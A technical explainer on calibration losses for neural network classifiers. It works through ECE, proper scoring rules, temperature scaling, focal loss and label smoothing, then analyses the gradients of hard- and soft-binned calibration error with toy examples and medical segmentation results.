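# Calibration losses for training neural networks: soft-binned ECE, soft AvUC and MMCE

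## What calibration means, and why trained networks lose it

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans into healthy and diseased. Most current classifiers are neural networks. They output a probability for every class and predict the class with the highest probability. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predictions are right. If a calibrated network gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 predictions, about 80 are correct.

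Calibration matters when a decision depends on a network's confidence as well as its label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a hospital should hand a case to a doctor when its diagnostic network does.

Large networks are often miscalibrated, usually because their probabilities are too high. The common fix, post-hoc calibration, leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a small function on held-out data to adjust its outputs. Calibration losses instead add a measure of miscalibration to the training loss, so that the network's own weights change to reduce it. *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, 2018) proposed one such measure, the maximum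 mean calibration error (MMCE). *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) added two more, soft-binned expected calibration error (SB-ECE) and soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration (S-AvUC).

### Confidence, correctness and the gap between them

Call the probability that a network gives to its predicted class the confidence, r. Let the correctness, a, be 1 if the predicted class is the true one and 0 if it is not. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

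P(a = 1 | r = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check calibration on a single prediction. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a prediction at confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Yet ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated as a group if seven of them are right. The usual tools therefore work on groups. A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

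The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions, with mean confidence confₘ and accuracy accₘ, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

A toy batch of ten predictions shows the arithmetic. Five have confidence 0.9, and three of those are right. Five have confidence 0.7, and four of those are right. With five bins of equal width, only two bins have anything in them:

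| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The network is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. With a single bin, the two errors would partly cancel. The mean confidence would be 0.8 and the accuracy 0.7, giving an ECE of 0.1.

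ECE in this form uses only the probability of the predicted class. Lane lists two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency. Multiclass calibration requires the entire vector of probabilities to be right at once, which matters when an unlikely outcome would be very harmful. Lane also counts 82 metrics, and the result of a comparison between methods can depend on which one the experimenters pick.

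### Proper scoring rules and their two parts

Standard training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), not ECE. The NLL, called cross-entropy when used as a training loss, is minus the logarithm of q, the probability that the network gives to the true class. A q of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a q of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303. The Brier score, which is older, is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the class's probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest).

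Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. They are also strictly proper, because no other report does as well. For an event with a true probability of 0.7 and a forecast p, the expected squared error is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². Its slope, 2p − 1.4, is zero only at p = 0.7, where the expected error is lowest. With absolute error instead, the expectation is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster does best by overstating the probability.

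Any proper score splits into two parts, a result that goes back to work on the Brier score in the 1960s. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write it as

expected loss = calibration error + refinement error.

Both parts depend on C, the frequency of each class among the cases that received the same output. The calibration error is the average distance between the output and C (squared distance for the Brier score, Kullback–Leibler divergence for NLL). The refinement error is the loss that would remain if the network gave C as its output. It is small when the network gives different outputs to cases from different classes.

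In the toy batch, we can treat each confidence as a forecast that the prediction is right and score it by (r − a)². The average score is 0.25, which is the sum of a calibration part, 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.05, and a refinement part, 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.20. Berta and colleagues proved that refinement error equals the lowest loss that any relabelling of the outputs can reach, so calibration error is exactly what a perfect post-hoc correction would remove. Here that correction would change every 0.9 to 0.6 and every 0.7 to 0.8, lowering the average score from 0.25 to 0.20.

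### Why a calibration term needs a primary loss

A classifier can achieve zero calibration error while ignoring its input. Suppose that 90% of the patients in a screening programme are healthy, and that a classifier outputs "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for every patient. It is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0, but it never finds a sick patient. Kumar and colleagues describe the general case, a model that always predicts the majority class at its base rate. Its calibration error is zero, but its refinement error is as large as it can be for a calibrated model, because its output carries no information about the input.

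Accuracy does not bring calibration with it either. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) notes that an accurate model can still be badly overconfident, and *ESD* (2023), which proposes a calibration loss of its own, draws the practical conclusion that training has to pursue the two goals jointly. The objective then has the form

total loss = primary loss + β × secondary loss.

The primary loss trains the network on the task, and the secondary loss, weighted by β, measures miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues used NLL as the primary loss and chose β by cross-validation. Karandikar and colleagues also tried other primary losses and added a penalty on large network weights. If β is too small, the secondary loss has no effect, and if it is too large, training starts to favor the base-rate predictor. Binned ECE cannot serve as the secondary loss because its hard bins give no usable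 gradient.

### How training on NLL produces overconfidence

In theory the secondary loss is redundant. NLL is strictly proper, so a network that minimised it over the true distribution of the data would output the true probabilities and therefore be calibrated. But training minimises NLL over a finite set of examples, and a large network can classify all of them correctly and then keep lowering the loss.

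A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the NLL is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the true class's logit exceeds the other one. At m = 2 the network is right, with confidence 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Doubling the weights of the last layer raises the margin to 4, which leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.018. So gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, and the loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinite weights. But on a new example that the network gets wrong by a margin of 2, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02.

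Guo and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. In further experiments, calibration worsened with depth, width and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The most informative evidence is a training curve in which the ResNet overfitted late in training, as measured by NLL on test images, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Engineers watching accuracy could miss this overfitting because it affected the probabilities but not the predicted labels. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established causation.

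Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, the test NLL rose entirely because of misclassified images; it kept falling on correctly classified ones. Test ECE rose over the same period. Early stopping was a poor remedy, because keeping the checkpoint with the best validation ECE improved calibration but gave significantly higher test error.

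A simple model makes it plausible that accuracy and calibration can diverge in this way. Berta and colleagues analysed a linear classifier on data from two Gaussian clouds. Its refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Its calibration error also depends on the vector's length, and for a given direction it is zero at exactly one length, which training may not reach. If the vector points the right way but is too long, the classifier predicts well but its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

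Memorisation may not be the whole explanation, though. Lane's review cites a proof that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters, and a finding that a network's architecture matters more for calibration than its size.

### Temperature scaling, focal loss and label smoothing

Temperature scaling is the standard post-hoc method and the baseline that any calibration loss has to beat. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Engineers choose T by minimising NLL on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. The predicted classes don't change because the logits stay in the same order. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% this way.

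A single temperature cannot lower some confidences and raise others, as the toy batch requires. If the batch came from a two-class problem, minimising NLL on it would give T ≈ 2.8. The confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 would become 0.69 and 0.58, and ECE would fall only from 0.2 to about 0.16. The large gains from temperature scaling on real networks suggest that their miscalibration is mostly of the uniform kind that a single temperature can fix.

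Focal loss changes the primary loss instead. It multiplies the NLL by a factor that shrinks as q, the predicted probability of the true class, rises. The resulting loss is −(1 − q)^γ × log q, with γ set by the user. The gradient formula that Mukhoti and colleagues derive implies that, at γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 produces about 3% of the gradient it would under NLL, while one with q = 0.2 produces a slightly larger gradient than under NLL. This removes most of the pressure to raise probabilities that are already high. However, focal loss is not in general a proper scoring rule.

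Label smoothing changes the true class's target to 1 − α + α/K and every other class's target to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is a smoothing parameter. For ten classes and α = 0.1 these are 0.91 and 0.01, so pushing q beyond 0.91 increases the loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes this as an approximate penalty on differences between the logits. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 0.150 with ordinary targets, 0.024 with smoothed targets, and 0.021 with ordinary targets followed by temperature scaling. On ImageNet, smoothing gave 0.035 and temperature scaling 0.022, although they had not tuned α much there. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) also found, on CIFAR-10, that a temperature-scaled network with ordinary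 targets was calibrated as well as a smoothed one, or better.

Focal loss and label smoothing reduce a network's confidence without measuring its calibration, so they do this whether or not the network is overconfident. The size of the reduction depends on γ for focal loss and α for label smoothing.

### Recent networks err in both directions

That last point has become more important because overconfidence is no longer a safe assumption. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet. The three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were more accurate than the older ones but worse calibrated, and they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. A training loss that only lowers confidence would presumably make ConvNeXt's calibration worse.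 Temperature scaling can raise or lower confidence, and it reduced the two networks' ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

On heavily corrupted versions of the images, correcting EVA with a temperature fitted on clean images raised its ECE, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and 0.034 at the highest. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where the two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had the best accuracy and the best calibration after fine-tuning. Hekler and colleagues could not say whether architecture, pretraining data or regularisation explains the underconfidence.

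Calibration seems to depend a good deal on how many times a network passes over its training data. Berta and colleagues point to evidence that large models trained with a single pass are roughly calibrated, and that fine-tuning, which makes repeated passes over a smaller dataset, often undoes this. The old mechanism is also easy to reproduce. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and found that ECE dropped to nearly zero on the training set but stayed high on the test set.

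## Why binned calibration error is a poor training signal

Hard-binned ECE is a poor training signal because its gradient does not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, and in small batches it often points the wrong way. Researchers usually dismiss ECE as a training loss for a different reason. Gradient descent depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and sorting predictions into bins is all-or-nothing. Karandikar and colleagues call ECE untrainable because bin membership has zero derivative, and Kumar and colleagues reject it as "highly discontinuous". This verdict is a little too strong, since hard-binned ECE has a nonzero gradient almost everywhere and at least two research groups have trained on hard bins.

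### What the gradient contains

The count nₘ in the ECE formula cancels against the averages inside the bin, which leaves

ECE = (1/n) Σₘ |Σᵢ uₘ(rᵢ)(rᵢ − aᵢ)|,

where uₘ(r) is 1 if confidence r falls in bin m and 0 otherwise. Each confidence appears twice, once as a number in its bin's sum and once in the function that selects the bin. Let sₘ be +1 if bin m is overconfident and −1 if it is underconfident. The product rule then gives

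∂ECE/∂rᵢ = (1/n) Σₘ sₘ [uₘ(rᵢ) + u′ₘ(rᵢ)(rᵢ − aᵢ)].

With hard bins, u′ₘ is zero inside every bin and does not exist at the edges, so the second term drops out. The first term survives, and the derivative for a prediction in bin m is

sign(confₘ − accₘ) / n.

In the toy batch of ten, the five predictions at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.6, so each has a derivative of +0.1. The five at 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.8, so each has a derivative of −0.1. A gradient step therefore lowers every 0.9 equally and raises every 0.7 equally, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

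NLL, by contrast, raises the confidence of right predictions and lowers that of wrong ones. If the toy batch comes from a two-class problem and the loss is the batch average, the derivative with respect to confidence at 0.9 is −0.11 for a right prediction and +1.0 for a wrong one, which is nine times as large in magnitude. In terms of the decomposition of proper scores, the ECE gradient can reduce the calibration error but carries no information about how to reduce the refinement error.

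### Jumps at the bin edges

The missing term, u′ₘ(rᵢ)(rᵢ − aᵢ), is the only place where a prediction's own correctness would enter the gradient. Its effect shows up in the loss as a jump. Take one of the five predictions at 0.9 and lower it until it sits just above 0.8, the edge between the two bins. The ECE is then 0.19. What happens at the edge depends on the prediction:

| Prediction that crosses the edge | ECE just above 0.8 | ECE just below 0.8 |
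|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In the toy batch, which starts with a calibration error of 0.2, moving a wrong prediction out of the overconfident bin halves the error, but moving a right one out increases it. The gradient is the same for both until they reach the bin's edge, so gradient descent may push a right prediction across and end with a higher loss than it started with. Soft bins let predictions move between bins gradually, so the gradient includes the effect of changing bins.

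The absolute value causes a smaller problem. The gradient keeps its full size until a bin's gap closes and then changes sign, so steps of fixed length overshoot and the mean confidence oscillates around the accuracy. Karandikar and colleagues also use a version that squares the gaps, averages them over the predictions and takes the square root. On the toy batch, its derivatives are +0.134 and −0.045, in proportion to the gaps of 0.3 and 0.1. But the square root has no derivative at zero, so when every gap is zero, computing the gradient directly divides zero by zero. Leaving out the root or adding a tiny constant under it avoids this.

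### Correctness passes through an argmax

Correctness also depends on the weights, because the network predicts whichever class has the largest logit. This choice, the argmax, stays the same under small changes to the logits, but switches abruptly where two logits tie for largest. The derivative of a is therefore zero wherever it exists. *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) divides ECE into accuracy, confidence and binning, and notes that only confidence is differentiable.

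Kumar and colleagues had the same problem with MMCE, although it has no bins. They treated correctness as a constant during backpropagation and passed the gradient through the confidences alone. A calibration term built this way can reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy only by moving confidence towards accuracy, not by making more predictions correct. That seems reasonable, since the primary loss already trains the network for accuracy.

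Bohdal and colleagues tried to remove this obstacle by replacing accuracy with a differentiable estimate. They estimated the rank of the true class as 1 plus a sum of steep sigmoid functions, one for each rival class. Each sigmoid is near 1 if the rival's logit is larger than the true class's and near 0 if it is smaller. Their soft accuracy is 2 minus this rank, or 0 if that is negative. When the true class leads clearly, its rank and soft accuracy are both about 1, and when it ties with one rival for the largest logit, the soft accuracy is 0.5. Combining soft accuracy with soft bins gives a fully differentiable ECE, which they call DECE.

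When Bohdal and colleagues added DECE directly to cross-entropy for an 18-layer ResNet, calibration improved but accuracy fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 4.23% to 3.80% while test error rose from 4.99% to 10.24%. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 8.79% to 4.40% while test error rose from 22.85% to 29.49%. The experiment changed ECE's binning and accuracy terms together, so it cannot show which change raised the test error. It does show that making every part of ECE differentiable is not enough to make it a good loss. Bohdal and colleagues had expected little from this use of DECE because networks are usually well calibrated on data they have memorised, and they mainly used DECE to tune label smoothing on held-out images.

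### Small batches show error where there is none

Suppose five predictions share a bin, and each has a confidence of 0.8 and a 0.8 probability of being right. The accuracy of five predictions can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and it equals 0.8 in 41% of batches. In 33%, all five are right and the bin looks underconfident by 0.2. In the remaining 26%, the bin looks overconfident. The absolute gap between confidence and accuracy averages 0.13 over batches, although the true calibration error is zero.

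The same thing happens with any finite bin. If nₘ predictions are each right with probability p, their accuracy varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/nₘ. Deviations in both directions count as positive once the absolute value is taken, so the average gap is above zero, at roughly √(2p(1 − p)/(πnₘ)) for large bins. With 500 predictions at 0.8 it is about 0.014. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the bias of the squared gap for the general case, where confidences differ within the bin:

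bias = (Var(a) + Var(r) − 2 Cov(r, a)) / nₘ.

When all the confidences are equal, the last two terms are zero and the bias is p(1 − p)/nₘ, or 0.032 for the bin of five. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that ECE compares the confidences with a histogram fitted to the same data, so noise in the histogram inflates the result.

The bias is largest when the model is well calibrated, which is the state training aims for. In a calibrated bin the true gap is zero, so sampling noise can only increase the measured absolute gap. In a bin with a true gap of 0.3, noise can raise or lower the measured gap, and these errors mostly cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found that the bias grew as the true error fell for every estimator it compared. The simulated models in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022)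 show the same pattern for ECE.

With absolute gaps, the bias can move the minimum of the loss and so affect training, which a constant offset would not do. Suppose the five predictions in a bin share a confidence of 0.9 and have a true accuracy of 0.9. All five are right in 59% of batches, and the gradient step then raises their confidence. In the other 41%, a step of equal size lowers it. The average step is therefore upwards, away from perfect calibration. The average loss falls from 0.118 at a confidence of 0.9 to 0.100 at a confidence of 1, so training on such batches would make the network overconfident.

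Absolute error, used as a scoring rule, has the same flaw, and the two losses are identical when each bin holds one prediction. The minimum is always less than 1/nₘ away from the true accuracy p, so this shift matters for bins of five predictions but hardly at all for bins of a thousand. Squaring the gaps without taking a square root afterwards avoids the problem, because the noise then adds the same p(1 − p)/nₘ to the expected loss at every confidence and leaves the minimum at p.

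Wider bins hold more predictions, which reduces noise, but they also let opposite errors cancel, as in the toy batch. Minderer and colleagues note that binning always biases the estimate downward and sampling always biases it upward. With a batch of 128, no bin width safely avoids both biases.

### A hospital model with an ECE loss

*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann et al., 2024) used ECE as a loss with no soft approximation. The networks used the first 48 hours of a patient's intensive-care records to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The data came from a public dataset of 21,139 patients. One model was an ensemble of 33 transformers, and the other was a single transformer with two Bayesian layers, whose weights are probability distributions.

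The ECE loss trained only a calibration layer in these networks, not the whole network. The layer multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a bias, so it has six parameters for two classes. This is closer to post-hoc calibration than to the losses of Kumar and Karandikar, and it should have been an easy case. Even so, the loss with fixed bins destabilised training for the ensemble, though not for the Bayesian model.

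Two changes made it work. The first was to draw the bin edges at random and average the loss over several sets of edges. This probably helped because a prediction that falls in an overconfident bin under some edges and an underconfident bin under others gets a weaker push than the full one, up or down, from a single set. Averaging does not restore the missing term, because backpropagation through each set of bins still treats membership as constant. The second change was to add cross-entropy. Without it, the layer could set its matrix to zero and predict the base rates from the bias alone.

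With both changes, the calibration curves of both models lay close to the diagonal. But the evidence for the loss itself is limited, because Lindenmeyer and colleagues were studying uncertainty on unfamiliar patients and did not compare their ECE loss with temperature scaling. Their printed formula also lacks the absolute value, presumably because of a misprint. Without it, overconfident and underconfident bins would cancel.

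### Hard bins in medical segmentation

Hard bins have worked better in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan. *Average Calibration Error* (Barfoot, Garcia Peraza Herrera and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss named marginal L1 average calibration error, or mL1-ACE. For each class, the loss sorts the voxels of an image into 20 bins by their predicted probability of belonging to that class. In each bin, it takes the absolute difference between the mean predicted probability and the share of voxels that belong to the class. It then averages these differences over bins and classes.

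The loss compares probabilities with labels rather than with whether the winning class is correct, so it needs no argmax. It also gives every bin equal weight. With C classes and M bins, the derivative of the loss with respect to a voxel's probability is ±1/(C × M × nₘ), where nₘ is the number of voxels in the bin. A voxel in a bin of a thousand therefore gets a gradient a thousand times larger than one in a bin of a million. Most voxels in a scan are obvious background with probabilities near zero, and they dominate ECE. Equal weighting gives more influence to uncertain voxels, many of which lie at the edge of an organ or tumour.

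The first test used brain-tumour scans, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, and the result depended heavily on the primary loss. Many segmentation networks train on Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the predicted and true regions and is known to produce overconfident probabilities. Adding mL1-ACE to Dice loss cut the average calibration error from 0.25 to 0.14 and left the Dice score, which measures overlap and is 1 at best, at 0.87. Temperature scaling only cut the error to 0.24. But a network trained on cross-entropy alone had an error of 0.13 and a Dice score of 0.86, and adding mL1-ACE lowered these only to 0.12 and 0.84. Most of the gain with Dice loss therefore came from correcting miscalibration that cross-entropy does not cause.

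In a stricter follow-up test, *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) added a calibration term to a primary loss of Dice plus cross-entropy, with all three terms weighted equally. It compared hard bins, overlapping soft bins and temperature scaling on heart, abdominal, brain-tumour and kidney scans. The table gives the average calibration error, computed for each scan and then averaged.

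| Dataset | Primary loss only | With temperature scaling | With hard mL1-ACE | With soft mL1-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (heart) | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| AMOS (abdomen) | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.087 |
| BraTS (brain tumour) | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| KiTS (kidney) | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.109 |

Averaged over the four datasets, hard bins reduced the error by 16%, about the same as temperature scaling (15%), and neither had much effect on the Dice score. Soft bins reduced the error by 33%, but the Dice score fell significantly on every dataset except the kidney scans. The largest drop was on the brain tumours, from 0.905 to 0.888.

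When Barfoot and colleagues pooled the voxels of all scans before computing the error, temperature scaling did better than hard bins on the abdominal and brain scans, and hard bins did better on the other two. The pooled errors on the kidney scans were 0.046 for hard bins, 0.085 for soft bins and 0.088 for temperature scaling. Cysts are one of the classes, but more than half of the kidney test scans contain none. On the scans with every class present, soft bins again did better.

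The design favours the losses over temperature scaling in two ways. Training with the losses minimised nearly the same quantity that the table measures, while temperature scaling minimised cross-entropy. The gains were limited on ordinary ECE, which neither loss reduced significantly on the abdominal or kidney scans. The temperature was also fitted in a single pass over a small validation set (10 scans for the heart data) at a learning rate of 0.001, which may have been too short to find the best value.

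Hard bins did at least need little tuning. On the heart scans, the Dice score barely changed between 5 and 100 bins, and it dropped noticeably only at the highest of seven weights for the calibration term, ten times the default. With soft bins, the Dice score fell as the number of bins rose. The missing term is a likely reason. The soft bins here are triangles whose sides have a slope of M, so u′ₘ is five times as large with 100 bins as with 20. Barfoot and colleagues similarly suggest that narrower bins sharpen the gradients, which then flatten the probabilities too much.

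### Whether the number of pixels explains the difference

In their 2024 paper, Barfoot and colleagues attribute the success of hard bins to the number of voxels. Each bin averages over so many that they call hard binning "sufficiently differentiable". One scan can have more than 100 million voxels, whereas a classifier makes one prediction per image, so a batch yields perhaps a hundred predictions.

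A large bin makes the sign of the gradient more likely to be correct. "Differentiability" is not quite the right word for this benefit, since the gradient sign(confₘ − accₘ)/n also exists in a bin of five. For a calibrated bin at 0.8, the spurious gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.13 with five predictions to 0.003 with 10,000, and the displacement of the minimum becomes negligible.

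Those figures assume independent predictions, and neighbouring voxels are far from independent. If a network misses part of a tumour, it gets thousands of adjacent voxels wrong at once. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, derived a bound on sampling error that accounts for this dependence, for a post-hoc method that replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin. The bound's variance term grows with R², where R adds up a pixel's influence on itself and on the later pixels in its bin. Independent pixels have R = 1. If R were 10, then 10,000 pixels would count for no more than 100 independent ones.

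On nine datasets, Viti and Holler found that the method performed worse than a bound assuming independence implied. Counting pixels still helped a great deal, and 50 calibration images were enough for useful guarantees. A scan is therefore equivalent to many independent predictions, though far fewer than its number of voxels. The benefit is smallest in the middle bins, which contain few predictions but get as much weight in mL1-ACE as the crowded ones.

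The number of voxels is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Lindenmeyer and colleagues fitted six parameters on top of already trained networks, while Barfoot and colleagues trained whole networks with two other losses to stabilize training. The argmax cannot explain the difference, because both groups compared class probabilities with labels. A cleaner test would train the same segmentation network several times, computing the calibration loss on a smaller random sample of voxels each time.

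Using more voxels also doesn't restore the term missing from the gradient. Each crossing of a bin edge changes the loss by less, but more voxels cross, and the gradient omits the effect of every crossing. This may be why soft bins reduced the calibration error twice as much as hard bins on the same scans, with the same number of voxels.

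## Soft bins: making calibration error differentiable

Soft bins overlap, so each prediction belongs partly to several bins, with weights that add up to 1. A small change in its confidence changes these weights slightly, so the calibration error no longer jumps when a prediction crosses a bin edge. Karandikar and colleagues built SB-ECE by keeping the ECE formula and replacing only the function that assigns predictions to bins.

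### Membership by degrees

They wanted a prediction's membership of a bin to rise as its confidence approaches the bin's centre and to fall beyond it. They also wanted a parameter, T, that sets how closely the soft bins resemble hard ones. (They call T a temperature, but it has nothing to do with temperature scaling.) For M bins of equal width with centres c₁ to c_M, they chose

uₘ(r) = exp(−(r − cₘ)²/T) / Σₖ exp(−(r − cₖ)²/T).

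This is a softmax over negative squared distances. With five bins, the centres are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A confidence of 0.85 has a squared distance of 0.0025 from the top centre and 0.0225 from the next one down, so its membership of the top bin is e^(0.02/T) times its membership of the next. At T = 0.01 the ratio is 7.4, and the top bin gets 88% of the prediction. At T = 0.001 the ratio is nearly 500 million. As T approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit and the bins become hard, except for a prediction exactly on an edge, which has equal membership of the two adjacent bins at every T.

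The outermost bins differ slightly from the others because their membership keeps rising past the centre. At T = 0.01, membership of the top bin rises from 0.982 at its centre, a confidence of 0.9, to 0.9997 at a confidence of 1.

### From memberships to a calibration error

The rest is ordinary ECE arithmetic with weights. Each soft bin has a size, a mean confidence and an accuracy:

Sₘ = Σᵢ uₘ(rᵢ)

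confₘ = Σᵢ uₘ(rᵢ) rᵢ / Sₘ

accₘ = Σᵢ uₘ(rᵢ) aᵢ / Sₘ

The simpler of two variants of SB-ECE compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

SB-ECE = (Σₘ (Sₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the soft counterpart of ordinary ECE, and p = 2 squares the gaps. For the toy batch of ten, with five bins and p = 1, the hard-binned value was 0.2. The soft-binned values are 0.193 at T = 0.01 and 0.118 at T = 0.04. They come almost entirely from three bins:

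| T | Bin centre | Soft size | Confidence | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 5.00 | 0.896 | 0.604 | 0.146 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.91 | 0.704 | 0.796 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.001 |
| 0.04 | 0.9 | 4.66 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.098 |
| 0.04 | 0.7 | 4.18 | 0.764 | 0.736 | 0.011 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.009 |

The error shrinks at the higher T because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside the wider bins. At T = 0.04, each prediction at 0.9 has 27% of its membership in the bin centred on 0.7. The five predictions at 0.9 add more overconfidence to that bin than the five at 0.7 add underconfidence, so the bin is slightly overconfident. As T rises further, SB-ECE falls towards 0.1, the batch's ECE with a single bin.

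### Comparing accuracy with each prediction's own confidence

The other variant skips the averaging of confidences and compares a bin's accuracy with the confidence of each prediction in it:

SB-ECE = ((1/n) Σᵢ Σₘ uₘ(rᵢ) × |accₘ − rᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

Karandikar and colleagues trained their networks on this version. On the toy batch with p = 1, it gives 0.195 at T = 0.01 and 0.140 at T = 0.04, so cancellation reduces it less.

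A drawback of using individual confidences is that a perfectly calibrated network doesn't score zero. Suppose a network's predictions at 0.9 are right 90% of the time and those at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. With unlimited data, the version with mean confidences is zero at every T. The version with individual confidences is 0.007 at T = 0.01 and 0.071 at T = 0.04, because the accuracy of an overlapping bin mixes the two groups and matches neither. For p = 2, the square of the version with individual confidences is exactly the square of the version with mean confidences plus the average variance of the confidences inside the bins. Training on the version with individual confidences therefore also pulls the confidences in a bin together, which works against refinement.

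Narrow bins keep this pull small. With 15 hard bins, p = 1 and confidences spread evenly within each bin, a calibrated network would score 1/60, or about 0.017. Karandikar et al. argue that NLL plus SB-ECE is a proper scoring rule in the limit of infinite data, since the true probabilities minimise NLL and also bring SB-ECE to zero. But their proof covers the variant with mean confidences, and because of the pull it does not carry over to the variant they trained with.

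### What the gradient gains

For the simpler variant with p = 1, the earlier formula for the ECE gradient still holds, with sₘ as the sign of each bin's error. But the membership term, u′ₘ(rᵢ)(rᵢ − aᵢ), no longer drops out. Differentiating the softmax gives

u′ₘ(r) = (2/T) × uₘ(r) × (cₘ − c̄(r)),

where c̄(r) is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the prediction's memberships. A rise in confidence moves membership from the bins below this average to the bins above it. The factor rᵢ − aᵢ is negative for a right prediction and positive for a wrong one. The toy batch has four kinds of prediction, with these derivatives:

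| Prediction | Hard bins | T = 0.01 | T = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, right | +0.100 | +0.082 | +0.093 |
| 0.9, wrong | +0.100 | +0.224 | +0.138 |
| 0.7, right | −0.100 | −0.139 | −0.080 |
| 0.7, wrong | −0.100 | +0.002 | +0.373 |

A positive derivative means that gradient descent lowers the confidence. At T = 0.01, it pushes the confidence of a wrong prediction at 0.9 down almost three times as strongly as that of a correct one. At 0.7, it raises the confidence of the correct predictions and barely changes that of the wrong one. The variant with individual confidences has nearly the same derivatives (+0.072, +0.210, −0.139 and +0.002).

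At T = 0.04, cancellation leaves an average derivative of +0.011 at 0.7, so a gradient step slightly lowers the group's mean confidence even though the group is underconfident.

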